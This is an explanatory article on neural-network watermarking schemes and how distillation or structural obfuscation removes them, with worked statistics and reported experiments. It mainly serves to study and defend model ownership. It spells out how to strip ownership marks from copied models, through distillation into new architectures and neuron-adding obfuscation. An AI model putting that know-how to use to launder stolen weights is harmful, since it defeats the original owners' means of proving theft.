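# Removing model watermarks by distillation into a different architecture, and what it costs

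## What is a model watermark, and how could a distilled copy escape it?

A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a neural network places in it to recognise copies later. The practice comes from digital media, where publishers hide marks in images, audio and video to prove where a file came from. Owners watermark networks because training a good one takes a lot of data, computing and expert labour, while copying the finished file takes almost none. A company that sells a network, or rents out access to it, may find that a rival's product behaves much like its own, even though the rival claims to have trained it independently. The company then wants evidence that a third party would accept.

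The copier can leave the original network untouched, train a new network to imitate it, and sell the new one. The usual method is knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher, in this case the watermarked network. The student can have a different architecture, meaning different kinds of layers, or layers that differ in number, size or connections, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start out random. The teacher's behaviour carries over to the student, but the watermark may not.

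Distillation is also an everyday engineering technique, which is partly why the disputes are bitter. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, but also called distillation a legitimate and widely used training method. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar charge against six companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, distil models. Anthropic's figures come from accounts and traffic on its own service,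 whereas a watermark would put evidence in the copied model itself.

### Two procedures and a secret key

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a systematic test of eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, describe every scheme as a pair of procedures. Embed takes a secret key, a message m and a network, and returns a marked network. Extract takes the key and any network at all, and returns a message m′. The key holds whatever the owner needs to find the mark again, for instance a set of images or a string of numbers. To check a suspect, the owner runs Extract on it and compares the result with m. The watermark success rate is the share of the message's N positions that agree:

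d = (number of positions i where m′ᵢ = mᵢ) / N

The owner declares the watermark present if d reaches a decision threshold θ. However, a real copy may fall below θ, and an unrelated network may land above it. The watermark also has to withstand a hostile copier. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists what designers assume a copier can do: prune the network (delete weights), fine-tune it (train it a little further), quantize it (round its weights), wrap its prompts, or distil it.

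Watermarking schemes differ in where they place the mark. A white-box watermark is placed in the model's weights or in its internal activations, the intermediate values a network computes on its way to an answer. For example, the scheme that Uchida and colleagues published in 2017 writes bits into the weights of a single layer. The owner needs access to the suspect model's internals to check such a mark, and a rival who offers only an online service is unlikely to provide it. *ArmSSL* (2026), which proposes a black-box scheme, describes this as a significant practical limitation. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, describe a slow way around it, in which the owner first gathers evidence by querying the suspect model and then obtains its weights through law enforcement.

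A black-box watermark can be checked using only the suspect model's answers to queries. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) picked 100 abstract images, gave each a random label (one was labelled "automobile") and added them to the training data. A set of secret inputs with prearranged answers is called a trigger set. Large networks have enough capacity to memorise these arbitrary labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the watermarked network returned the prearranged label for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked network did so for 7. The watermark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, which was 93.8% with it and 93.4% without.

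A dishonest owner could cheat by showing some images to a rival's network, recording its answers and presenting them as a trigger set. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set beforehand, which keeps the triggers hidden and stops the owner from changing them. In a dispute, the owner reveals the trigger set to a judge, who checks it against the commitment. The judge has to keep it secret, because anyone who knows the triggers can retrain a network to answer them differently.

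### How a student learns from a teacher

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed treating a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than as the values of its weights. On this view, the knowledge can survive a change of architecture if the new network is able to represent the same mapping.

Distillation begins with a set of inputs, which need not have labels. The teacher processes each one and computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. A function called softmax turns these logits z into probabilities q:

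qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. Suppose a teacher model with three classes receives a photograph of a cat and computes the logits 8, 3 and 0.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.03% |
| Probability at T = 5 | 63.7% | 23.4% | 12.9% |

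A hard label gives only the top answer, "cat". Soft labels give a probability for every class, so they also show that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. At T = 1, the dog is already twenty times as probable as the truck, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Raising the temperature T softens the distribution, which makes both probabilities large enough to influence training.

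The student then processes the same input at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss. In the version of Hinton and colleagues the loss has two parts:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q₁)

Here p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities, q for the student's, q₁ for the student's probabilities at T = 1, and y for the true label. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. It differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, by a term that depends only on the teacher. Minimising the first part therefore minimises the student's divergence from the teacher, which is lowest when the two agree exactly. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels, and a copier who has no true labels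 can set α to 1.

The cat example shows what the temperature does. The gradient of H(p, q) with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. Suppose an untrained student gives every class a probability of one third. At T = 1, training pushes the dog and truck scores down almost equally hard, with gradients of 0.327 and 0.333. At T = 5, it pushes the truck score down about twice as hard as the dog score, so the student learns the ordering from a single picture. Higher temperatures also shrink these gradients, roughly as 1/T², which the factor T² in the loss offsets. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

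Soft labels can greatly reduce a small network's errors. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one made 146 with ordinary training. Training the smaller network with soft labels at T = 20 cut its errors to 74.

The distillation loss does not refer to the watermark. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, argue that this is why marks disappear. A typical scheme stores its mark in spare capacity that is nearly independent of the main task, while distillation trains the student only on the main task. The argument is persuasive but not a proof, because soft labels can teach a student about inputs it never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training inputs, and after they corrected the student's bias against that class, it still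 recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

### What the copier has, and what the owner can check

A copier who has stolen the weights can read the logits, choose any temperature, and prune or fine-tune the network directly. A copier with only a customer's access can send queries and collect answers, which are full probabilities or just the top label, depending on the service. Lukas and colleagues use "distillation" only for the temperature method with stolen weights, and call it "retraining" when the student learns from the probabilities that a service returns. Both are knowledge distillation in the wider sense.

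White-box verification depends on the copier having stolen the weights, because the owner looks for marked weights inside the suspect model. A copier who only sent queries never had those weights, so the owner could win a court order, read every weight of the suspect, and still find nothing. Black-box verification can at least be tried in both cases, since any suspect model, however it was made, will give some answer to a trigger.

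### When a removal counts as successful

Lukas and colleagues count a removal as successful if the student's watermark success rate is below the decision threshold and its test accuracy is at most five percentage points below the teacher's. The accuracy condition excludes trivial removals, such as setting all weights to zero, but it is fairly generous. Their CIFAR-10 teachers scored 94.2%, so a student at 89.2% would qualify, even though its error rate would be 10.8%, compared with the teacher's 5.8%. A copier who wants to sell the student might find that loss of accuracy unacceptable.

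The first condition depends entirely on θ, and Lukas and colleagues found that the papers behind the schemes they tested gave no method for choosing it. For a trigger set with random labels one can work it out. Take 100 triggers and ten classes. An innocent network, one whose maker never had access to the owner's, hits each prearranged label with probability 1/10. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, point out that this holds however lopsided the network's own preferences are, because the owner drew the labels without regard to it. The number of matches X then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance of at least m matches is

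P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(100, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to 100,

where C(100, j) counts the ways to choose j triggers out of 100.

| Matches the owner requires, out of 100 | Chance that an innocent network passes |
|---|---|
| 15 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 4.0% |
| 18 | 1.0% |
| 21 | 0.08% |
| 25 | about 1 in 76,000 |

Experimental results are close to the calculated values. Lukas and colleagues generated 100 keys, tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks, and allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. For the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, this gave a threshold of 0.1504, or 16 matches in practice. Poursiami and colleagues used 50 triggers, for which the formula gives a threshold of 11 matches at the 1% level and an exact false-alarm rate of 0.935%. They observed a rate of 0.925% in 36,000 trials with unrelated keys on handwritten digits.

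The calculation does not apply to every kind of mark. An unrelated network matches about half of any string of random bits, so Lukas and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.58 for the Uchida scheme. For another scheme, which overlays images with noise and gives them all the same target label, the threshold rose to 0.49, presumably because a network that happens to assign the noise to that class scores many hits at once. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes a verification rule that subtracts the hits expected by chance, ten in the example above. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which derives target labels from the owner's digital signature, estimates each suspect model's bias toward particular classes before setting its threshold.

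Poursiami and colleagues mainly studied an alternative kind of classifier, but for comparison they also marked conventional networks on four datasets. On handwritten digits, the marked network matched all 50 triggers. They then trained a student of the same architecture using only the marked network's top answers to ordinary inputs. The student matched 5 triggers on average, which is exactly what chance predicts and far below the threshold of 11, and it lost 0.9 points of accuracy. On the other three datasets, the conventional students also fell to about chance and lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points of accuracy. All four removals therefore meet both conditions, though one does so narrowly.

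A student that matches 40 triggers out of 100 is harder to judge. The binomial test treats this as overwhelming evidence of copying. But under Adi and colleagues' original rule, the student would not count as a copy, because the rule allows a suspect to miss only a small fraction of the triggers, about the error rate one tolerates on the main task. Owners who test many suspects have good reason to set a high threshold, since with a threshold of 16 matches they would accuse one innocent firm in 25. However, a higher θ also makes the watermark easier to remove. Two studies can therefore run the same experiment but, because they use different thresholds, disagree about whether the watermark survived.

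### What a removal costs

Yan and colleagues measure the price of any removal method along four dimensions.

1. Lost performance: the copier wants to profit from the network, and a clear drop in quality defeats the purpose.
2. Training cost: a method that uses as much computing as training a network from scratch saves the copier little.
3. Data: the original training set is usually private, and even a public collection of similar inputs adds to the bill.
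4. Knowledge of the watermark: normally the owner alone knows which scheme is in use, at least until a dispute begins, so a method that depends on such knowledge may be useless in practice.

They judge that distillation demands a lot on the second and third counts, because it involves substantial training and most versions need inputs from the teacher's own domain to limit the performance loss. It can demand little on the fourth, since the loss above contains neither the key nor any guess about the scheme. How much the second count matters depends on the assumed copier. Yan and colleagues assume someone unwilling to commit anything near the resources needed to train from scratch, whereas Lukas and colleagues assume unlimited computing and record running times only to judge how practical each attack is.

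## Why can a mark in the weights not be read from a different architecture?

White-box schemes read a mark from a fixed place in a network, such as one layer with its neurons in a particular order. Distillation into a new architecture replaces the values at that place and sometimes removes the place entirely. The oldest of these schemes shows both effects, and several later ones reuse its arithmetic.

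### Reading bits out of a layer

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of T bits in one convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of L filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the layer's input. That input arrives in D channels, one for each feature that the previous layer detects. A filter covers S × S positions and has separate weights for every channel. To extract the bits, the owner does the following:

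1. Average the L filters, position by position. The order of the filters is arbitrary, since anyone can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match, and the average does not depend on it.
2. Flatten the averaged filter into a single vector w of M = S × S × D numbers.
3. Multiply w by a secret matrix X with T rows and M columns. X is the key, and the owner drew its entries at random from a standard normal distribution.
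4. Turn each of the T results into a bit, 0 if the result is negative and 1 otherwise.

An unmarked network gives random bits. To obtain chosen bits b instead, the owner adds an embedding loss E_R to the ordinary training loss E₀:

E = E₀ + λ · E_R

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ)

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much the mark counts in training. The gradient of E_R with respect to the weight wᵢ is Σⱼ (yⱼ − bⱼ) Xⱼᵢ. So if bit j should be 1 but yⱼ is only 0.4, training moves w slightly along row j of X, which raises yⱼ. Each bit depends on all M weights, so no single weight has to change much.

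A network with a 256-bit mark had a test error of 7.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. The mark has to go in during training, while the network can still adapt to it. When Uchida and colleagues forced the bits into a finished network without regard to its task, the error had risen to 10.6% by the time every bit was correct.

This mark is robust as long as the marked weights stay in the network. All 256 bits survived fine-tuning, as well as the deletion of 65% of the layer's weights. With 80% deleted, two bits were wrong.

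### Marks in activations, and passports

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) puts the mark in the activations instead of the weights. The owner runs secret inputs through the network, records the activations of a chosen layer and averages them for each class. Each average is a vector with one number per feature of the layer. The owner multiplies this vector by a secret matrix, applies σ, and counts values above 0.5 as ones. Training includes two extra loss terms. One gathers the activations of each class into a tight cluster, and the other, a cross-entropy like the one above, moves the centres of selected clusters until they give the right bits.

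Passport schemes tie the mark to how well the network performs. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which multiply each channel by a learned scale and add a learned offset. In DeepIPR, one of two passport schemes that Yan and colleagues examined, the owner instead computes these values from a secret input, the passport. The filters of the preceding layer process the passport, and the averaged result is the scale. The signs of the scales encode the owner's signature, and the network must also perform well with the passport layer in place. This makes it hard for someone else to forge a rival claim of ownership.

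All three designs require a layer of known size. Uchida's matrix has one column for every number in w, the DeepSigns matrix has one row for every feature, and the length of a DeepIPR signature depends on the number of filters.

### When the key does not fit

Suppose the owner puts a 256-bit mark in a 3×3 layer with 256 input channels. The vector w then has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers, and the secret matrix has 256 rows and 2,304 columns. A copier distils the network into a slimmer student whose corresponding layer has 128 input channels. The student's vector has only 1,152 numbers, so the owner cannot multiply it by the secret matrix to extract the bits.

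The owner averages the marked layer's weights over its filters, so the key still fits if only the number of filters in that layer changes. But each layer's filters produce the next layer's input channels, so the key will not fit a student with fewer filters in every layer. Some students have no corresponding layer at all, because they have fewer layers than the teacher or use no convolutions.

The owner could make the sizes match by dropping half the columns of the matrix or by padding the student's vector with zeros. However, the owner drew the matrix at random, and the student's weights are independent of it. Each sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ is then normally distributed with mean zero, so each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the student's weights are.

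The number of matches among 256 such bits has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. It falls between 112 and 144 (44% to 56% of the bits) about 96% of the time. Consistent with this, an unmarked network in an experiment by Uchida and colleagues got 53.1% of the bits wrong, which is 136 out of 256, or one standard deviation from the mean.

Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.58 with 100-bit keys. With 256 bits, the same threshold would require 149 matches, and chance produces at least that many about once in 190 attempts. Chance produces at least 166 matches about once in a million attempts.

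These odds hold only if the owner makes a single attempt. An owner whose key fits no layer has many choices, including which layer to test, which columns to drop and where to put the padding. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one reaches 149 matches is about 10%. A judge would therefore have good reason to reject any resizing method the owner chose after seeing the suspect network.

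### Weight-based marks after distillation

Yang and colleagues tested four weight-based marks on networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, and the student had two of 800. They trained the teacher on 80% of the training data and the student on the other 20%, using both the true labels and soft labels at T = 5 for the student. Each network trained for 500 epochs, or passes through its data. These details and the figures below come from the 2019 version of the paper. A journal version with two additional authors was published in early 2026.

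Uchida's mark carried 256 bits, and the other three each carried about 3,000, as much information as the labels of 1,000 trigger images. Yang and colleagues rescaled the watermark success rate so that 1 means every bit is right and 0 means no better than chance, so a score of 0.80 means 90% of the bits are right.

| Where the mark is | In the teacher | After fine-tuning | In the distilled student |
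|---|---|---|---|
| Least significant bits of the weights | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Signs of the weights | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Correlation between the weights and the message | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Averaged weights (Uchida's scheme) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The students scored 98% on the test set, the same as the teachers. Fine-tuning had damaged every mark except Uchida's, but distillation removed all four.

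The zeros are not very surprising. Yang and colleagues explain that the student has an entirely new set of weights, so the weights that held the mark are gone. They considered this so clear that their larger distillation experiments cover only marks in a network's answers. The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy would hold on harder tasks, since handwritten digits are easy enough that a network with two thirds as many neurons per layer can classify them just as well.

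Their other pair of networks, for CIFAR-10, is a useful test of the role of architecture because the student's first three convolutional layers had exactly the same dimensions as the teacher's. The teacher had four convolutional layers, two with 64 filters and two with 128, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 neurons. The student had one fewer convolutional layer and 200 neurons in each fully connected layer. In the second convolutional layer, both networks have an averaged filter of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers, so an owner who had marked that layer in the teacher could apply the key to the student without any resizing, but should still get random bits.

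### Fresh weights and a new layout

A student trained from fresh weights loses the mark even if it has the teacher's exact architecture. Distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs, and a great many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For instance, a layer's 64 filters can be arranged in 64!, or roughly 10⁸⁹, different orders without changing the network's outputs, provided the next layer changes to match. Uchida's averaging makes the mark independent of filter order, but the weights can still vary in many other ways without affecting the outputs, and the distillation loss doesn't steer the student towards weights that encode the owner's bits.

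Lukas and colleagues trained students with the teacher's architecture and students with a different one. They report that almost none of the eleven schemes withstood attacks that train a new network. The exceptions they discuss, such as Jia and Blackmarks, are black-box schemes.

Soft labels do not themselves destroy the mark. In one experiment, Uchida and colleagues put a mark into a finished, unmarked network by training it further on its own soft labels with the embedding loss, E_R, added. The test error was 7.75%, compared with 7.86% for the same procedure without a mark. A copier leaves E_R out when distilling, and could not compute it anyway without the secret matrix.

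Ordinary distillation compares only the final outputs, so it does not make the student reproduce a mark in the teacher's activations, even though activations are closer to behaviour than weights are. Even a student that learned the teacher's features would probably have them in a different order. When Lukas and colleagues shuffled the neurons in the hidden layers of marked networks, which changes none of the answers, DeepSigns was the only scheme they tested that lost its mark. Passports have a similar problem. The student's filters are new, so the scales that the owner computes from them should have random signs, and the student has never learned to work with a passport layer.

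A change of architecture matters on its own when the copier keeps the teacher's weights. The copier might build the student partly out of the teacher's layers, or convert the whole network into a different structure that computes the same function. In both cases, the marked weights could still be in the suspect network, but the owner's procedure would not find them. Uchida and colleagues warned in 2017 that "network morphism", a family of methods for such conversions, could be a severe attack on their mark, and left the question for future work.

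### Changing the structure without any training

In 2023, Yan and colleagues added neurons to marked networks without changing the output for any possible input. This requires no training, data or knowledge of the watermark. The network they marked with Uchida's scheme scored 91.55% both before and after the change.

Yan and colleagues added neurons to models marked with nine published schemes: five that mark weights, two that mark activations and two that use passports. In eight of them, the owner's extraction procedure could no longer run because it could not handle a layer of unexpected size. Yan and colleagues then added a step that trims each layer back to the expected size, but most of the marks were still unreadable. With DeepIPR, for example, the hidden text "this is my signature" turned into gibberish, with 51% of its bits wrong. Another scheme stores a QR code in the pattern of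 deleted weights. Adding 1% more neurons made the code unscannable, although trimming the layers helped this scheme more than the others.

This takes the copier far fewer resources than distillation and does not reduce the network's performance at all. But unlike distillation, it always requires the stolen weights. The result is also less final, because the marked weights are still in the network, rescaled and mixed in with others.

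Whether an owner can recover the mark depends on whether they have kept the original network. Yan and colleagues wrote a program that finds and removes the extra neurons. When the program had no original network for comparison, all nine marks stayed below the decision threshold, because it could not determine how the copier had rescaled the weights. They expect that an owner who has kept the original could restore the order and scale of the neurons, and so recover the mark.

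*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a repair method called CANON. CANON runs a set of test inputs through the suspect network and looks for neurons whose responses are proportional to one another. It then merges or removes the redundant ones and adjusts every later layer that uses their output. Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on the same nine schemes in four architectures, using handwritten digits. In every case, the repaired weights matched the original weights, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. Accuracy did not change, and most repairs took less than a minute.

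Jiang and colleagues also say that CANON does not need the original network. This is true of the repair, but their figures suggest that, for most schemes, an owner would still need to keep a copy of the original to read the mark. When they extracted the bits without first matching the repaired weights to the original, eight of the nine schemes stayed near chance. In one architecture, for instance, between 43% and 60% of the bits in Uchida's mark were correct. The exception was RIGA, a variant of Uchida's scheme that replaces the secret matrix with a small neural network. It recovered about 90% or more of its bits.

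CANON repairs a suspect network before the owner applies an existing watermarking scheme. Jiang and colleagues write that defences against this kind of evasion remain rare, and that most watermarks designed to be robust assume the owner knows where in the network to look. Their method does not carry its corrections through attention layers, which are central to language models.

### Could an owner undo distillation in the same way?

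CANON works because the copier's change leaves the network's function exactly the same. The effects of any added neurons must therefore cancel out, or add up to those of the neuron they replace, in every later layer that uses them. The owner can detect and reverse the pattern this leaves. Jiang and colleagues write each change as a matrix M that relates the old activations to the new ones, y_old = M · y_new, and the owner repairs the network by finding matrices that lead back to a compact network.

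A student only approximates its teacher. Its weights are not a rearranged version of the teacher's, so there is no original arrangement to restore. The owner can compare the two models neuron by neuron, but has no reason to expect the neurons to match, even after accounting for differences in their order and scale.

The owner could instead fit a translation, a formula that converts the student's weights or activations into the teacher's layout, and look for the mark in the result. Finding the mark in translated weights proves nothing, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can turn any network's weights into the teacher's, even if that network's maker never had access to the teacher. With DeepSigns, an unrelated network could also pass a test on translated activations, even if the owner fits the translation on ordinary inputs and only then tests it on the secret ones. DeepSigns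 stores its bits in the average activations of each class, and any network that separates the classes well gives the translation enough information to reproduce those averages, so the mark could come from the translation itself.

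## Does a secret trigger response pass from teacher to student?

An owner tests for a trigger set by querying the suspect model, so the owner can run the test on a student with a different architecture, as long as the student accepts the same kind of input and chooses among the same classes. The student may still fail the test, because distillation may never have taught it the trigger responses.

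Distillation trains the student to match the teacher on a set of inputs, usually ordinary examples of whatever the teacher classifies. The set does not include the triggers, because only the owner knows them and most look nothing like ordinary examples. The loss therefore does not push the student towards the prearranged answers. When given a trigger, the student answers according to its training on ordinary inputs, much as an unmarked network would.

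This argument has a gap because a student can learn to recognise inputs it has never seen, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with 3s. The teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs might carry some trace of the triggers that the student could learn from. Whether the watermark survives therefore depends on how close the triggers are to the distillation inputs and how much they alter the teacher's outputs on those inputs. Both depend on the kind of trigger.

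### How owners plant triggers

Adi and colleagues added two of their abstract trigger images to every batch of 100 training images. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 500 batches, so each trigger appeared about ten times per epoch and each ordinary image once. They added the triggers either from the start of training or while further training a finished network. Both versions learned every trigger, but the marks planted from the start held up better under fine-tuning. The method also worked on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the marked network gave all the prearranged answers and an unmarked one gave none.

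These marks are hard to remove by further training. Adi and colleagues retrained a marked CIFAR-10 network on a different image collection, then restored its original output layer, and it still gave the prearranged answer to 72% of the secret triggers. They did not test distillation, and their security proof does not cover it. The proof assumes that the copier has much less computing time than training an accurate network requires, because anyone who can train one from scratch can get a network without the mark.

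Owners can also stamp a logo or a small grid on some ordinary training images and give all of these the same target label. The network learns to assign any image with the stamp to the target class, so the owner can later test it with stamped images that were not in the training set. Security researchers call this a backdoor and mostly study it as an attack. Noise triggers work the same way, with a pattern of noise in place of the logo.

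Adversarial examples lie much closer to ordinary data. These are ordinary images with small, calculated changes that make a network misclassify them. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, generate them from training images with the formula

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

where J is the training loss and ε is a small number. The formula shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The owner keeps some changed images that fool the network and an equal number that do not, and then fine-tunes the network until it classifies all of them correctly. One of the examples is a handwritten 2 that the network had read as a 9. The prearranged answers here are the true labels, and the mark consists of small shifts in the boundaries between classes.

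### Memorised late and rarely used

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of trigger sets to the way networks learn them. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 together with 1,000 random images that had random labels, and plotted its accuracy on both during training. The network learned to classify the real photographs first and memorised the random images later. Other researchers had found the same order in networks trained on noisy data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network stores the triggers in neurons and connections largely independent of the main task. Ordinary inputs barely use these parts, which therefore have little influence on the outputs a student learns from.

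The curves show when the network learns the triggers, which is only indirect evidence of where it stores them. The effects of other removal methods fit the explanation better. A watermarked network for recognizing handwritten digits still responded to all 1,000 triggers after Yang and colleagues pruned 40% of its weights, and also after they rounded the weights or fine-tuned the network on new data. We would expect this if training on ordinary data hardly changes the connections that hold the triggers.

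Distillation had a very different effect. The triggers were drawings made by a random walk, in which a point starts at the centre of a blank image and moves one pixel at a time. The students were the smaller networks described earlier. Yang and colleagues also distilled unmarked teachers for comparison. The table shows their rescaled scores converted back into numbers of matches. Chance would produce about 100 matches.

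| Task and temperature | Accuracy, student of marked teacher | Matches out of 1,000 | Accuracy, student of unmarked teacher | Matches out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, T = 5 | 98.4% | 132 | 98.4% | 116 |
| Digits, T = 10 | 98.3% | 133 | 98.2% | 118 |
| Digits, T = 15 | 98.2% | 129 | 98.2% | 117 |
| CIFAR-10, T = 5 | 81.6% | 129 | 81.7% | 105 |
| CIFAR-10, T = 10 | 80.9% | 100 or fewer | 81.0% | 107 |
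| CIFAR-10, T = 15 | 80.2% | 102 | 80.3% | 102 |

The teachers had matched all 1,000, so the students lost almost all of the watermark, and it made no real difference to their accuracy. Yang and colleagues' summary of the digits experiment lists the result at T = 5 as zero, which is a slight exaggeration. An unrelated network would reach 132 matches less than once in a thousand attempts, and the binomial test from earlier requires only 124 at a 1% false-alarm rate. By that test, the owner's claim would succeed against all three students in the digits experiment.

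A judge should be cautious about such a verdict, though. The students of the unmarked digit teacher matched 116 to 118 of the same triggers, so the random labels probably happened to suit networks of this kind. That leaves an excess of 12 to 16 matches, which could be a faint trace of the triggers in the soft labels or just variation between training runs. Even with 10,000 triggers on CIFAR-10, the students of marked teachers matched at most about 1,036, well within the range of chance.

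### Copying from top answers alone

A copier who receives only hard labels (the teacher's top answer for each input) gets even less information about the triggers. Shafieinejad and colleagues showed in 2019 that these labels are enough to copy a network without its watermark. They trained students on them alone and tested logos, noise and abstract images as triggers.

Poursiami and colleagues provide a harder test of the memorisation explanation, because their main subject, hyperdimensional classifiers, has no spare neurons in which to store triggers. A fixed encoder turns each input x into a vector h(x) of 10,000 numbers. The classifier stores one vector of the same length for each class, called a prototype, and picks the class whose prototype points most nearly in the direction of h(x). In the simplest version, the prototype of a class is just a sum:

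c = Σ h(x) + R · Σ h(t)

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples x of the class, and the second over the triggers t that the owner assigned to it, each repeated R times. Both sums go into the same 10,000 numbers. When the classifier compares a new ordinary input x′ with this prototype, the triggers contribute R · Σ h(x′)·h(t). Each product is small because encodings of unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles in so many dimensions. The triggers therefore have little effect on ordinary answers, even though they share all their storage with the main task. Yang and colleagues' separate connections may thus be only one way to make the triggers independent of the main task.

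Poursiami and colleagues tested this simple version and two others that adjust the prototypes only after mistakes. The triggers were geometric patterns for image tasks and random vectors for the other tasks. Repeated triggers making up 1% of the training data were enough to embed the mark in those two versions, while the simple version needed between 7.5% and 50%. As with the conventional networks described earlier, the student was a new classifier of the same type as the teacher, so a change of architecture cannot explain the loss of a mark. It was trained on the teacher's top answers for a separate fifth of the original training set. The table gives the range across the three versions.

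| Task | Matches expected by chance, out of 50 | Matches required at the 1% level | Students' average matches | Accuracy loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.0 | 11 | 4.0–4.3 | 2.1–5.0 |
| Images of clothing | 5.0 | 11 | 4.0–4.3 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Spoken letters | 1.9 | 7 | 2.7–3.7 | 6.0–6.8 |
| Movement from phone sensors | 8.3 | 16 | 7.7–9.3 | 2.0–5.6 |

Every student failed verification in each of three repetitions. Poursiami and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as competitive, which is fair for most of them. Eight of the twelve combinations of task and version lost no more than five points, and four lost more, including all three for spoken letters. Training the stolen classifier further was much less effective at removing the mark. The two versions that learn from mistakes kept at least 42 of their 50 matches on average, even though the training rotated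 some prototypes by more than 20 degrees.

Their explanation is that the copier queries the teacher only with ordinary inputs and never reaches the region where the triggers lie. This is simpler than the memorisation account, and it may be sufficient for hard labels, because triggers that don't change the teacher's top answers to ordinary inputs cannot influence a student that learns only from those answers.

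### Soft labels that leak memorised answers

Soft labels can pass on far more. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 classes. They matched classes to sequences at random, so the model could only memorise them. They then trained students on this teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences, at a temperature of T = 20, and tested them on the rest. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences gave the memorised class for 21%, 52% and 65% of the unseen ones. Guessing would have been right 0.1% of the time.

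The mechanism is easier to follow in a linear classifier with two classes. Such a teacher has d weights w and computes a single logit, z = w·x, whose sign decides the class. Each input the copier sends, paired with the logit it gets back, gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, so the copier can solve for all of them with d independent equations. Behrens and Zdeborová used d = 1,600. A teacher of that size can memorise random labels for nearly 3,200 inputs, so it can memorise 2,000. A student that sees 80% of these has 1,600 equations, just enough to recover the teacher exactly, including its memorised answers to the 400 inputs the student never saw. In their experiments, students that saw about 80% or more of the inputs got at least 99% of the unseen answers right.

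The leak depends on how much detail the soft labels keep. At very low temperatures they become almost the same as hard labels and lose the information about other memorised examples. Behrens and Zdeborová also found, in small networks, that setting the lowest probabilities to zero made students worse at recovering unseen answers. They suspect that the common practice of keeping only the few highest probabilities would have the same effect. Returning full probabilities may therefore give a service's owner a better chance of finding the watermark in a copy, but it also makes the network easier to copy.

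However, these students learned from memorised examples of the same kind as those in the test, which a copier would not normally have. It was as if the copier had obtained half of a trigger set and distilled on that. A copier who uses photographs gets the teacher's logits on inputs where abstract triggers matter much less. Yang and colleagues' students are the more relevant test because they learned from soft labels on ordinary images, and they picked up at most a trace of the trigger response. Behrens and Zdeborová also used synthetic data and mostly gave the student the teacher's architecture. Solving for the teacher's weights makes sense only if the student has the same architecture, and a student with a different one can at best approximate the teacher's function.

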